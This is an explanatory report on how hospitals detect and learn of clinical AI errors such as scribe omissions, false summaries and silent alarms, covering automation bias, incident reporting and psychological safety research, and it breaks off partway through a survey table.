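# Getting hospital staff to report clinical AI errors: psychological safety, just culture, reporting channels and assigned roles

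## Clinical AI errors and how hospitals learn of safety problems

Clinical AI is machine-learning software that produces notes, scores, alerts, image readings or advice for patient care. Some of its output is wrong, and a hospital often finds out only because a nurse, doctor or technician tells someone. Whether staff speak up depends on whether they feel safe doing so, how the hospital judges the person who was using the tool, where reports go, and who is responsible for acting on them. Patient-safety researchers were studying these factors long before clinical AI arrived.

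Suppose a patient at a routine clinic visit tells her doctor that she has been losing weight, that she is tired all the time, and that one of her medicines has changed. An AI scribe, software that drafts the visit note from a recording of the conversation, is running on the doctor's phone. The draft reads well but leaves out all three details. The doctor skims it and signs. That afternoon, a nurse who had heard the patient's account opens the record to arrange follow-up and notices the omissions.

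The nurse is hypothetical, but physicians at the University of California, Davis, found this omission in their own draft notes during a two-month pilot in 2024 (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). It scored 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 meant a potential for serious and imminent harm if nobody corrected the draft. The nurse can tell the doctor, who adds a line to the note, but that corrects only one record, and the same scribe continues to draft notes in all the other rooms.

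### What the tools do and how they go wrong

An AI error is an output, or a missing output, that is wrong or unsafe for the patient, whether or not harm follows. Staff can encounter one almost anywhere in the hospital. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) places AI at every stage of diagnosis, from sorting patients on arrival to interpreting images and planning care.

Scribes and other writing tools mostly go wrong by leaving something out or making something up. In the Davis pilot, physicians checked 356 drafts and found omissions in 18% and inventions, usually called hallucinations, in 11.5%. Another 9.3% contained something that had been said but that the scribe put in the wrong place, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. About one draft in twenty had an error that the physicians thought could do serious harm. The physicians were volunteers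 rating their own notes, so these percentages are rough. Even a short omission can be important. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* includes a case from England in which a scribe dropped the first word of "null demyelination", a test result meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage, and the patient heard that the damage was there.

Tools that summarise existing records can fail in the same way. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a healthy London man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening. A nurse taking his blood the next day questioned the diagnosis, and together they found AI-generated summaries in his file. The man later traced the diabetes diagnosis to one of these. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary also listed likely heart disease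 and placed the hospital in "Health City".

Alerting tools can fail to send an alert that was needed, or send one when nothing is wrong. A sepsis model estimates from a patient's data whether the patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When it misses a case, nothing appears on anyone's screen. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) cites analyses in which models trained on skewed historical data could underestimate risk in non-white patients, who would then get fewer alerts and slower treatment. Too many alerts can also cause harm. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025), an initial review of event reports from the state's hospitals, describes a case in which a new AI program on a monitoring device sent so many notifications that staff were reportedly late in finding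 an urgent one.

Software that reads X-rays and CT scans can miss a finding or mark one that is not there. The Pennsylvania sample contains such a misread, but also many more reports in which the software caught something a human reader had missed. Triage tools sort patients by urgency, and they typically err by assigning the wrong level, so that someone who needs a doctor now is told to wait or someone with a minor complaint goes to the front of the queue.

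Calling all of these "errors" is a choice, since a hospital could instead treat a bad summary as a software fault and leave it to the IT desk. Imperial College London's *Embedding AI Error Detection Into Primary Care Safety Culture* argues that family medicine practices should treat wrong outputs as safety errors, and classify, report and learn from them as they do with human errors. That seems right for hospitals too, because a patient whose symptoms are missing from a summary is at the same risk whether a person or a program left them out.

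### How incident reporting works

Hospital staff can already report safety problems by filing an incident report in the hospital's patient-safety reporting system, now usually through a web form. All US hospitals must keep a confidential system of this kind, according to *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019), a primer on PSNet, a federal patient-safety website. The first report tends to come from whoever was closest to the event, such as the nurse, pharmacist or physician caring for the patient when a medication error occurred. The hospital generally knows who filed the report, though a few systems are fully anonymous. The law protects whoever filed it unless the matter involves misconduct or a crime.

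ASHRM's *Patient Safety Tip Sheet* (2021), from the American society of hospital risk managers, advises staff to report any departure from usual care that injures a patient or poses a risk of harm. An adverse event is harm caused by medical care rather than by the underlying illness. A near miss is an error that someone caught, or that by luck did no harm. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) gives the example of a nurse who hands one patient's pills to the man in the next bed. He notices that they are not his and says so, but a confused patient might have swallowed them.

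Definitions of "near miss" vary, which matters when comparing figures between hospitals. Health.mil's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023), which gives the US military health system's definition, limits the term to events that never reached the patient and calls those that reached the patient without causing harm "no-harm events". If the patient with the missing medication change got a prescription based on the faulty note but came to no harm, that would be a near miss under PSNet's definition but not under the military one. PSNet's broader definition is more useful for AI errors because it covers all errors that cause no harm.

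Reports go to staff who work on safety or risk. At University of Utah Health, for example, the patient safety office pools the reports, looks for major trends and sends recommendations to facility leaders. ASHRM expects leaders to examine the process behind an event and change it where they can. The person who filed the report should then hear what came of it, but often does not. PSNet names this lack of feedback as a common reason doctors and other staff do not report.

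A reporting system contains only what people choose to report, so a count of reports cannot give the rate at which errors happen. But a report can alert a hospital to a problem that only one person has noticed. In a case that did not involve AI, the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority describes a nurse on a Sunday night shift whose pager had stopped receiving heart-monitor alarms. She sent herself a test page, then tested the other pagers on her unit, and none of them worked. She had a colleague watch the monitors and reported the problem. The outage covered the whole hospital, and no other unit had noticed. Engineers had the system working again by half past midnight.

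### Why an AI error differs from a single human slip

Nicoleta Economou runs the program that evaluates and governs more than 100 AI algorithms at Duke Health, a North Carolina health system. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) reports three reasons she gave in March 2026 why hospitals need to be able to trace safety problems to AI.

One problem with AI errors is that they can repeat. While a tired doctor who forgets to write down a symptom does so for one patient, an AI scribe that tends to leave out that kind of remark can do it for many patients and doctors before anyone notices a pattern, since each doctor sees only a few of the cases. Updates make this worse, as Joyce and colleagues note, because a new version can bring new risks to a tool that staff thought they knew.

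The early signs of trouble also do not look like safety events. Economou's list includes omissions, hallucinations, bias, disruption to the way people work, and over-reliance on the tool. Reporting systems developed around events such as falls and medication errors. A doctor who has to put the same missing detail back into her notes every afternoon may be the first person in the hospital to know that something is wrong, but she has no fall or wrong dose to report.

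Her last reason is that people may not know AI was involved. Patients often do not know when it is being used. In Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), one patient said of a scribe, "I had no idea it was even being used." Staff may not know either, since a monitor or dictation program can contain AI without anyone on the ward being aware of it.

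Economou's first reason does less to set AI apart from other equipment, since the dead pagers also put patients all over the hospital at risk at once. But a test page shows whether a pager works, and there is no similar test for AI output that looks plausible and is clinically wrong, which AHRQ warns these tools can produce. Somebody has to know what the patient said to catch the error. Economou was speaking from experience and gave no count of missed events, but her third reason has separate support in Pennsylvania. The Authority there found very few reports that named AI as a cause and cautioned that the true number could be higher, partly because reporters may not recognise AI or mention it.

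### The steps from error to correction

Fixing the AI scribe, and not just the note, requires someone to notice the error, recognize that the tool caused it, speak up about it, report it in a form others can use, and act on it. An error can be lost at any step. If 70% of errors made it through each step, only about one in six would lead to a correction. The 70% is an invented figure, and the calculation treats the steps as independent, though they surely affect one another.

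An omission is hard to notice because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. The nurse notices it only because she heard the conversation, and physicians often miss errors in the AI drafts they read.

She then has to connect the gap with the scribe, when the natural assumption is that the doctor forgot. In the London diabetes case, a spokesman for the NHS, Britain's public health service, attributed the false record to a "one-off case of human error" in which a member of staff spotted the mistake, got distracted and saved the uncorrected version. That may well be accurate, but it leaves out the program that wrote the false summary. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are bound to happen if the summaries are that bad.

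A staff member who notices an AI error in a note may tell only the doctor. She may hesitate to do even that, because the doctor is senior to her and has already signed the note. If she does speak up, the doctor will probably correct the record, and both may feel the matter is closed.

Staff have to file an error report as a separate step, and most don't. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied the comments that physicians at a large US hospital system could type into their scribe app after each visit. They found 467 comments over 50,123 visits. Of 470 physicians, 415 never wrote one, and a single user wrote 151. The errors described in the comments included wrong drug names, wrong doses and invented conditions. Dai and colleagues point out that physicians who don't comment may still have concerns, because they can correct an error without reporting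 it.

The report must also contain enough detail to be useful. A reviewer who reads "Note incomplete, corrected" would learn nothing about the AI scribe. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority asks people filing reports to write "AI" in the account, name the software or device, and describe the full context, contributing factors and outcome. Some hospitals, including Duke, are adding an AI flag to the reporting form.

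Someone with the authority to press the vendor for a fix, restrict the tool or switch it off must then act on the report. Joyce and colleagues find that clear accountability for each tool is often lacking in practice, so a well-written report can reach a safety office that does not know whom to send it to.

### Two meanings of "exception report"

The term "exception reporting" needs care because in England it already has an official meaning unrelated to software. NHS exception reporting is the contractual scheme through which resident doctors (doctors in training) report that their working day departed from the agreed schedule because they stayed late, missed a break or lost a planned training session. NHS Employers' *Framework agreement exception reporting* (2025) lists its purposes as safe working hours, a controlled workload, protected training and pay for extra work. Under the rules in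 force since February 2026, which NHS Employers' *Exception reporting reform FAQs* (2026) explains, a doctor has 28 days to file a report, and a copy goes to the hospital's guardian of safe working hours, who can impose fines. Doctors are not to use the scheme for an urgent danger to a patient, which they are to raise aloud at once and follow up through the local incident system, such as the widely used Datix.

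An AI exception report is a short report that an AI tool's output or behaviour departed from what the user judged correct. It is about the tool, not the user. The term has no official standing, but hospitals already collect such reports under other names, for example through the comment box in the scribe app. The thumbs-down button that Joyce and colleagues suggest for strange-looking outputs would be another way to collect them. The threshold is lower than for an incident report because nothing needs to have happened to a patient. A resident doctor in England who stays an hour late putting missing symptoms back into a scribe's notes might have reason to file both an NHS exception report for the extra hour and an AI exception report for the scribe. If one of those omissions had put a patient at risk, the doctor would also need to file an incident report.

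## Why staff miss AI errors or attribute them to something else

Hospitals that use AI to draft notes or messages usually rely on a clinician to read each draft and catch any errors. This is a vigilance task, which means watching for occasional errors in a long run of mostly correct material. People do such tasks badly, and do worse when they are tired, interrupted or overloaded, as hospital staff often are.

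Errors can be harder to catch when an AI tool is more reliable. A doctor who found nothing wrong in the last forty drafts has a sensible reason to skim the next one, and she usually loses nothing by doing so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) traces the idea to aviation research and reviews the evidence that the bias also affects doctors.

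In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment doesn't show how often radiologists are misled in practice, because products in clinical use err far less often than 12 times in 40 and no patient depended on the answers. But it suggests that experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions.

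Training, too, may give only partial protection. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through cases with a language model's advice. Those given advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those given the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. In another experiment, physicians did about as badly when wrong advice was attributed to a human expert as when the same advice was attributed to AI, which suggests that some of what people call automation bias is ordinary deference to advice.

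### The simulation behind the 75% figure

In March 2026, Healthcare Innovation reported Raj Ratwani as saying that when an AI-drafted reply to a patient contains an error, 75% of physicians miss it. Ratwani directs a research centre on human factors (how people work with equipment) at the US hospital group MedStar Health. He appears to have been referring to a simulation study that Biro and colleagues, some of them from MedStar, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025.

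Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the set-up. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to the kind of message that patients send through a hospital's website. They could edit each draft before sending it. Four drafts contained a significant error:

- a misspelled medication name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
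- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Only five of the 20 doctors caught the ketoacidosis. Each of the four errors got past 13 to 15 doctors (65% to 75%), according to the medical reference service epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one doctor dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% of the participants said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

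Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited a faulty draft and left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful reading would miss these cases.

The study is small and covers one region. None of the doctors was writing to a patient they knew, and knowing the patient's history might have made them check more carefully. More than a fifth of the drafts contained an error, and doctors might pay even less attention if errors were rarer in practice. The most important limit is that all the doctors worked from AI drafts. Some might have given the outdated vaccine advice without AI, because they did not know that the guidance had changed. The study therefore shows that physician review let most of these errors through (two thirds is a fairer summary than 75%), but not how much of the failure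 was due to automation bias.

### Newer tests, and errors that are harder to check

More recent tests still use older models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), published in September 2026, tested an assistant that ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with the assistant's suggestions on screen and some without. Overall, doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it.

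The researchers also looked at consultations in which the assistant's main suggestion was wrong. Doctors who could see the suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The difference suggests automation bias, but with so few doctors it could be chance (P = .09). At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

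There is less evidence on AI scribes. *From authoring to editing*, a 2026 paper on how trainee doctors should use them, points out that studies of scribes in use have measured documentation time and clinicians' workload, but not whether clinicians catch the errors. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) notes that physicians in the Davis pilot signed nearly 15% of notes without edits. Presumably some of those notes needed no edits.

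How easily a doctor can catch an AI scribe's error depends on what she can check it against. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, found verified errors in about a quarter of 565 notes, excluding invented names and dates that a patient record would have supplied. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The doctor who made the call can easily spot that error if she reads the line, but to catch a missing symptom she has to remember that the patient mentioned it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a tool more as its output becomes harder to verify.

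One would then expect reviewers to miss omissions more often than other errors, and *For the record*, a 2026 review of scribes, suggests they may. The evidence from human reviewers is mixed. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, point out that the physicians in Biro's planted-error study caught omissions about as often as outright mistakes, roughly a quarter to a third of each. But those physicians could compare the draft with the patient's message, whereas a doctor checking a scribe's note is often relying on memory of a conversation that may have been several patients ago. Even with the source document beside them, clinicians in another study that Fox and colleagues cite found only 50.4% of omissions.

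Human review can work much better than this. *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may have caught so many errors because a misheard word often makes the sentence nonsensical. AI scribes write fluent sentences even when the content is wrong, which may make their errors harder to spot.

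A second AI checking the notes may also miss errors, especially omissions. Fox and colleagues showed AI reviewers pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight versions of the reviewer scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the faulty note from the clean one when something had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something had been left out. Making the reviewer list every fact in the conversation and look for each one in the note helped, but the best version still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. The lead author works for a company that sells this kind of evaluation, so if anything he had reason to hope for better results.

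### When an alarm stays silent

A missed alarm is harder to notice than an error in a draft, which staff can at least read. When a tool fails to raise an alarm, the screen looks the same as it does when no alarm is needed.

CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* describes such a failure at Erlanger, a large hospital in Chattanooga. Erlanger used Sentri7, an AI program that compares drug cabinet records with patients' charts and flags medication that seems to be missing. From March 2025 a nurse anaesthetist took fentanyl left over from operations, at first once or twice a week and by June every day. Around the end of June his colleagues saw him slurring his words and swaying on his feet with his eyes closed. He failed a drug test and lost his job. The hospital then reviewed four months of his records and found about five occasions when Sentri7 had not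 flagged missing drugs, along with other discrepancies it should have caught.

Sentri7 monitors how staff handle drugs and gives no advice on treating patients, so it is a borderline case of clinical AI. The case is useful because someone later counted the alarms the software failed to raise. Without the colleagues' suspicions, the hospital would have had no reason to audit that nurse's records, and the lack of alarms would have suggested that the nurse had done nothing wrong. An earlier study had found the software faster than people at identifying 22 nurses already known to have taken drugs, but the study's main author worked for the company that then owned the software.

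Silent failures can also go on at a much larger scale. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers evaluated it. Sánchez recounts that when they did, across 38,455 hospitalisations, the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff had worked with it daily without recognising how poor it was. A nurse can tell that a particular alert is false, but someone has to collect and count all the cases to see that two thirds bring no alert.

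Staff can also look less carefully when the AI flags nothing. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that readers may take the absence of a prompt as a sign that there is no cancer.

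### Blaming the user, the settings or the patient's record

Staff who notice that something went wrong still have to work out what caused it. This can be difficult even after an investigation, as in the Erlanger case. According to the state nursing board's order, Sentri7 had been in an "initial learning phase" at the hospital. An executive at the company behind it, speaking generally, said the software has no such phase because the company trains it on nine to 12 months of a new hospital's past data. A drug-security pharmacist at Johns Hopkins thought such programs work less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and chart drugs differently. Terri Vidals, founder of Rxpert Solutions, suspected user error. She told CBS News that catching this sort of theft was "the most basics of basics for this software", and she thought there was probably more to the story.

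She may be right. But a hospital that blames user error is likely to retrain the user, and if the software was at fault, it will miss the next theft too. The hospital and the company both declined to discuss what happened, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Staff on a ward have even less information to work with. Ratwani said that people at the front line may meet a safety problem and "associate it with something completely different" from the AI behind it. MedStar has added a way to mark AI involvement in its safety reporting system, but a nurse can use it only if she already suspects the AI. Ratwani called it a weak solution because staff may not make that connection.

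Pennsylvania is a good place to look for the effect because its hospitals must report events whether or not they caused harm. Facilities there filed more than 300,000 reports in 2024, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, an interview with the state agency's data director. Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority (2025) searched the state's reporting database and found very few reports that blamed AI. In most of the reports in its sample, the AI had detected a problem or staff had been using it to prevent one. In several, the software found fractures that a radiologist had missed. In others, it warned staff that a patient was about to get out of bed, but they often could not get there before the patient fell.

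This may make AI look safer than it is, because reporters may not recognise AI or mention it. The Authority warned that even those who recognise it may not see how its design contributed to the event. When a clinician follows a poor AI recommendation, the mistake may go unnoticed until much later.

The Pennsylvania database may also undercount the AI errors that clinicians catch. Jones asks whether disregarding a recommendation that does not suit the patient should count as an event at all, and she thinks many clinicians may treat it as an expected part of working with AI. If they do, a radiologist who dismisses a false mark from the software has nothing to report. But when software finds a fracture that a radiologist missed, there is a human error to report, and the report mentions the software because it revealed the error. The balance of reports is therefore weak evidence of whether AI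 catches more errors than it makes.

People whose job is safety are also often unsure whether they have seen an AI error. ECRI (2026), a US patient-safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

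ECRI released the figures with an appeal for hospitals to send it reports of AI problems, and it did not say how it found the respondents, so the percentages may not hold for hospitals in general. The 35% is still worth taking seriously because the respondents read other people's reports, and more of them were unsure whether they had encountered an AI error than were sure they had.

### How many cases pass before the first report

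As a rough illustration, suppose a tool produces 1,000 wrong outputs and staff miss 75% of them, as in Ratwani's statement. They notice the other 250. Using two invented rates, suppose they connect half of those 250 with the tool and report 40% of the 125 they connect. The hospital then receives 50 reports, covering 5% of the wrong outputs.

If one fault keeps recurring and each case independently has a 5% chance of leading to a report, the first report comes on average with the 20th case (1 divided by 0.05). But there is a 36% chance that nobody has reported the fault after 20 cases, and it takes 59 cases for the chance of at least one report to reach 95%.

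| Scenario | Noticed | Tied to the tool | Reported | Reports per 1,000 errors | Average cases to first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% | 50% | 40% | 50 | 20 |
| Willingness to report doubles | 25% | 50% | 80% | 100 | 10 |
| Everyone is willing to report | 25% | 50% | 100% | 125 | 8 |
| Noticing doubles | 50% | 50% | 40% | 100 | 10 |
| Staff notice every error | 100% | 50% | 40% | 200 | 5 |

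Doubling people's willingness to report halves the wait, which is a large gain. But even a hospital that removed every reason for keeping quiet, including fear, would wait eight cases on average, because staff cannot report an error they did not see or blamed on something else. With these inputs, noticing has more room to improve than willingness to report. The exact numbers deserve little weight because they depend on the inputs. If staff notice a third of errors, which is closer to the average in Biro's simulation, the starting wait falls from 20 cases to 15.

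Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because twenty cases give twenty separate chances of a report only if the people involved differ in what they notice. Suppose a tool has four faults that occur equally often, and all staff always notice one and never notice the other three. Staff still notice 25% of errors, and the hospital still receives 50 reports per 1,000 errors. The visible fault produces its first report after five cases on average. The other three never produce one, however many patients they affect, and the hospital cannot tell this from the number of reports.

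Real blind spots are rarely so complete. In Biro's simulation, at least five of the 20 doctors caught each planted error. But doctors do seem to share some blind spots. In the Spanish study, doctors who never saw the assistant's wrong suggestion still reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. A doctor who would have made the mistake herself has no reason to question it when a tool makes it, and colleagues with the same training may not question it either. The cases also cluster. If one doctor sees all 20 cases and does not know what to look for, the hospital has had closer to one chance to catch the error than 20.

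Adding reviewers of the same kind therefore helps less than one would expect from the table. Someone with different information helps more, such as the nurse who heard what the patient said, or the patient, who knows whether he has diabetes. Routinely testing the AI on cases with known answers can find a fault that everyone on the ward has overlooked.

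## Psychological safety and the decision to speak up

A nurse who suspects that an AI scribe left out a symptom may hesitate to tell the doctor who signed the note, and a doctor who reports the error admits that she missed it. Because reporting a software error can embarrass the doctor, research on how hospital staff talk about human mistakes is also relevant to AI errors.

Much of that research concerns psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can ask questions, disagree or admit mistakes without being punished or humiliated. The idea dates from the 1960s, but Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies how organisations learn, found a way to measure it in teams. She came to the idea through a puzzling result in hospitals.

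### Why better-led units had more errors

In the early 1990s Edmondson joined a study of drug errors on hospital wards. Other investigators counted the errors, and she surveyed nurses about their managers and teams. She expected well-led units to have fewer errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, reports that across eight units, detected error rates were instead higher where nurses rated their manager and unit more highly. The pattern held when she accounted for how ill the patients were.

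In Behavioral Scientist's *The Intelligent Failure that Led to the Discovery of Psychological Safety*, Edmondson recalls wondering whether the good teams reported more mistakes than the others without making more. A second researcher interviewed and observed nurses on the units. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, Edmondson told him nothing about her findings or hypotheses, so they would not influence what he saw.

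He found that the units treated mistakes very differently. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes authoritarian units whose managers tended to wear business suits, and where a nurse who had made an error said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. In the two units that reported the most errors, according to CIO Insight, nurses said that documenting mistakes was normal, or that the drugs were so toxic that "you are never afraid to tell the nurse manager." These differences appeared between wards of the same hospital, so a hospital-wide average can hide a ward where staff are afraid to speak up.

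Edmondson studied only eight units and arrived at her explanation after seeing the data. The second researcher's visits make it more convincing, but they can't show how much of the gap came from willingness to report.

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, then tested the idea on 51 teams at a manufacturing company. The company made office furniture, and 427 team members answered the survey, according to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, which has the same title. They rated how far they agreed with seven statements about their team. One is "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you" (reproduced in University of South Carolina's *team psychological safety assessment*), and agreeing with it lowers the score. Others are about whether members can bring up problems and tough issues, and whether it is safe to take a risk (listed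 in a handout called *Psychological Safety*). The answers were reasonably consistent with one another (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect consistency).

Teams that scored higher on the scale did more of what Edmondson calls learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. Managers from outside the teams rated their performance, and the results fitted her prediction that psychological safety improves performance through this behaviour. She used "psychological safety" to mean confidence that the team will not "embarrass, reject, or punish someone for speaking up", and distinguished it from permissiveness and team cohesion. A close-knit team may be unsafe in her sense, because members who value harmony can be reluctant to disagree.

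Most later studies in hospitals use her scale or an adaptation of it. Its questions ask about "this team", which is a problem when the error comes from AI. A nurse may feel safe with the other nurses on her ward but unsafe with the doctor who signed the note, and she may never have met the person who manages the AI scribe. Her high score would be weak evidence that she will report the scribe's omission.

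### What a high count of reports means

The number of reports a ward files is the number of errors multiplied by the share that staff report. Suppose one ward has 200 errors in a year and reports 5% of them, while another has 100 errors and reports 30%. The first files 10 reports and the second 30. A manager who treats fewer reports as better would rank the second ward lower, although it has half as many errors and its staff are much more open about them. If the manager then criticises those staff, they have good reason to report less the next year.

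A hospital needs a separate count of errors, such as a check of sampled records, to tell whether a ward with more reports has more errors or more candour. Even in Edmondson's 1996 study, where trained investigators counted the errors, the count seems to have depended partly on what nurses were willing to disclose. She concluded that when errors have serious consequences, willingness to report may influence the detected error rate more than the errors themselves do.

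AI may make this comparison a little easier. Two wards' drug errors can differ because their nurses differ in skill or workload. But if both wards use the same version of an AI scribe with similar patients, the scribe will probably make errors at about the same rate on each. A large gap in reports per thousand notes would then suggest that staff on one ward notice more errors or report more of those they notice. A noisy ward or an unusual specialty could still raise the true error rate, so the hospital would want to compare some notes from both wards with what patients said.

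Comparisons over time have the same problem. Suppose a hospital runs a campaign to encourage reporting in the same month that a vendor updates its scribe, and the number of reports doubles. The campaign may have worked, or the update may have made the scribe worse.

### Nine studies of psychological safety and patient safety

Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, looked for studies that used recorded outcomes or reporting behaviour to test whether psychologically safe teams have safer patients. They left out studies that only asked staff how safe they thought their patients were. They found nine studies with 17,926 participants in total, about 88% of them nurses. Eight of the studies took place in the US. Five found a significant link, but each result needs qualifying.

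In psychiatric units, staff with higher psychological safety used physical restraint less but seclusion more. A study of 658 nurses found that, when psychological safety was high, reporting was linked to managers living up to the safety values they profess. However, the study's listed outcome is injuries to staff, not harm to patients. Among 318 employees of one hospital, higher psychological safety was associated with fewer reported errors. Teams with higher psychological safety may have made fewer errors, or they may have dealt with errors in conversation without filing reports.

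The fourth study, of Belgian nursing teams, is hard to interpret from the review. Montgomery and colleagues write in one passage that psychologically safer teams reported fewer treatment errors, but in another they treat the study as an example of psychological safety leading to more reporting.

The fifth is the most useful for AI. Researchers gave 78 staff of a radiation oncology department five scenarios about a patient with a pacemaker, each closer to harm than the one before. Staff who felt psychologically safer were more willing to report, and the difference was largest when the patient had nearly come to harm. Kingston, Dowell and Mossburg (2022), in *Annual Perspective*, describe this as a contrast between events that "nearly happened" and events that only "could have happened". A doctor who puts a missing symptom back into a draft before signing it is dealing with the second kind.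 If the result carries over to AI, psychological safety will do least to encourage reporting of these small corrections, which could give a hospital its earliest warning of a recurring fault.

Of the four studies that found no link, one looked at hospital infections, one at a safety checklist, one at whether patients got their medicines on time, and one at a training programme for operating-room teams. Many things besides team climate affect infections, so finding no link there is weak evidence against psychological safety. Montgomery and colleagues also cite a finding that is more troubling for hospitals that want more reports. In another study of radiation oncology staff, physicians expressed the highest psychological safety of any profession, yet the professions with lower scores were more likely to use the reporting system.

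Feeling safe is evidently not enough to make someone file a report. A senior doctor may feel free to complain about a scribe to anyone and still see no reason to fill in a form. This could partly explain why most of the physicians Dai and colleagues studied never commented on their scribe, although nobody measured how safe those physicians felt.

Montgomery and colleagues decline to draw a clear conclusion about patient safety, which seems right given so few studies with such varied outcomes. The evidence better fits the modest claim that fear keeps some staff quiet and that removing this fear makes it possible for them to report, though other obstacles may still stop them.

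### Two surveys of nurses who use AI

Two surveys from 2025 asked nurses about both psychological safety and AI. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk*, surveyed 162 triage nurses in nine Shanghai hospitals between June and August. All the hospitals used the same tool, which recommended one of four urgency levels based on a patient's vital signs and main complaint. The nurse made the final decision. Every participant had used the tool for at least three months.

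Jiang and colleagues adapted Edmondson's scale into three items about whether a nurse felt able to use the tool, question it or report concerns about it without blame. Nurses who felt safer had a more favourable attitude to using the tool (β = 0.401). A nurse one standard deviation above average in psychological safety tended to be about 0.4 standard deviations more favourable, holding constant how well the tool fitted the work of triage and how well it explained its recommendations. Fit with triage work had a somewhat stronger association with attitude (β = 0.483), and the coefficient for explanation was 0.385. Nurses with a more favourable attitude were in turn more likely to intend to keep using the tool.

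The survey also measured perceived risk, including worries about clinical error and legal responsibility. Nurses with more of these worries seemed less likely to turn a good opinion of the tool into an intention to use it. The effect was small, and its confidence interval included zero.

A favourable attitude is an odd outcome to want if the goal is to catch errors, because someone who likes a triage tool may question it less. The result is also weak evidence about teams. Jiang and colleagues treated psychological safety as each nurse's own perception, and nurses in the same emergency department gave answers no more alike than nurses in different ones. Edmondson defines psychological safety as a belief that team members share, so the Shanghai survey may have measured something closer to individual confidence.

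In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2025. The hospital was gradually introducing AI that scored patients' risk of deterioration, reordered task lists and suggested text for notes. Nurses read short scenarios and rated how likely they were to override (reject or change) the AI's output. In one scenario, a risk score marked a stable patient as high-risk, and the nurse could dismiss the alert.

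The researchers sorted the nurses into three groups:

| Group | Share of nurses | Intention to override | Psychological safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trusting | 26.8% | Lowest | Highest |
| Balanced | 41.0% | Middle | Middle |
| Resistant | 32.2% | Highest | Lowest |

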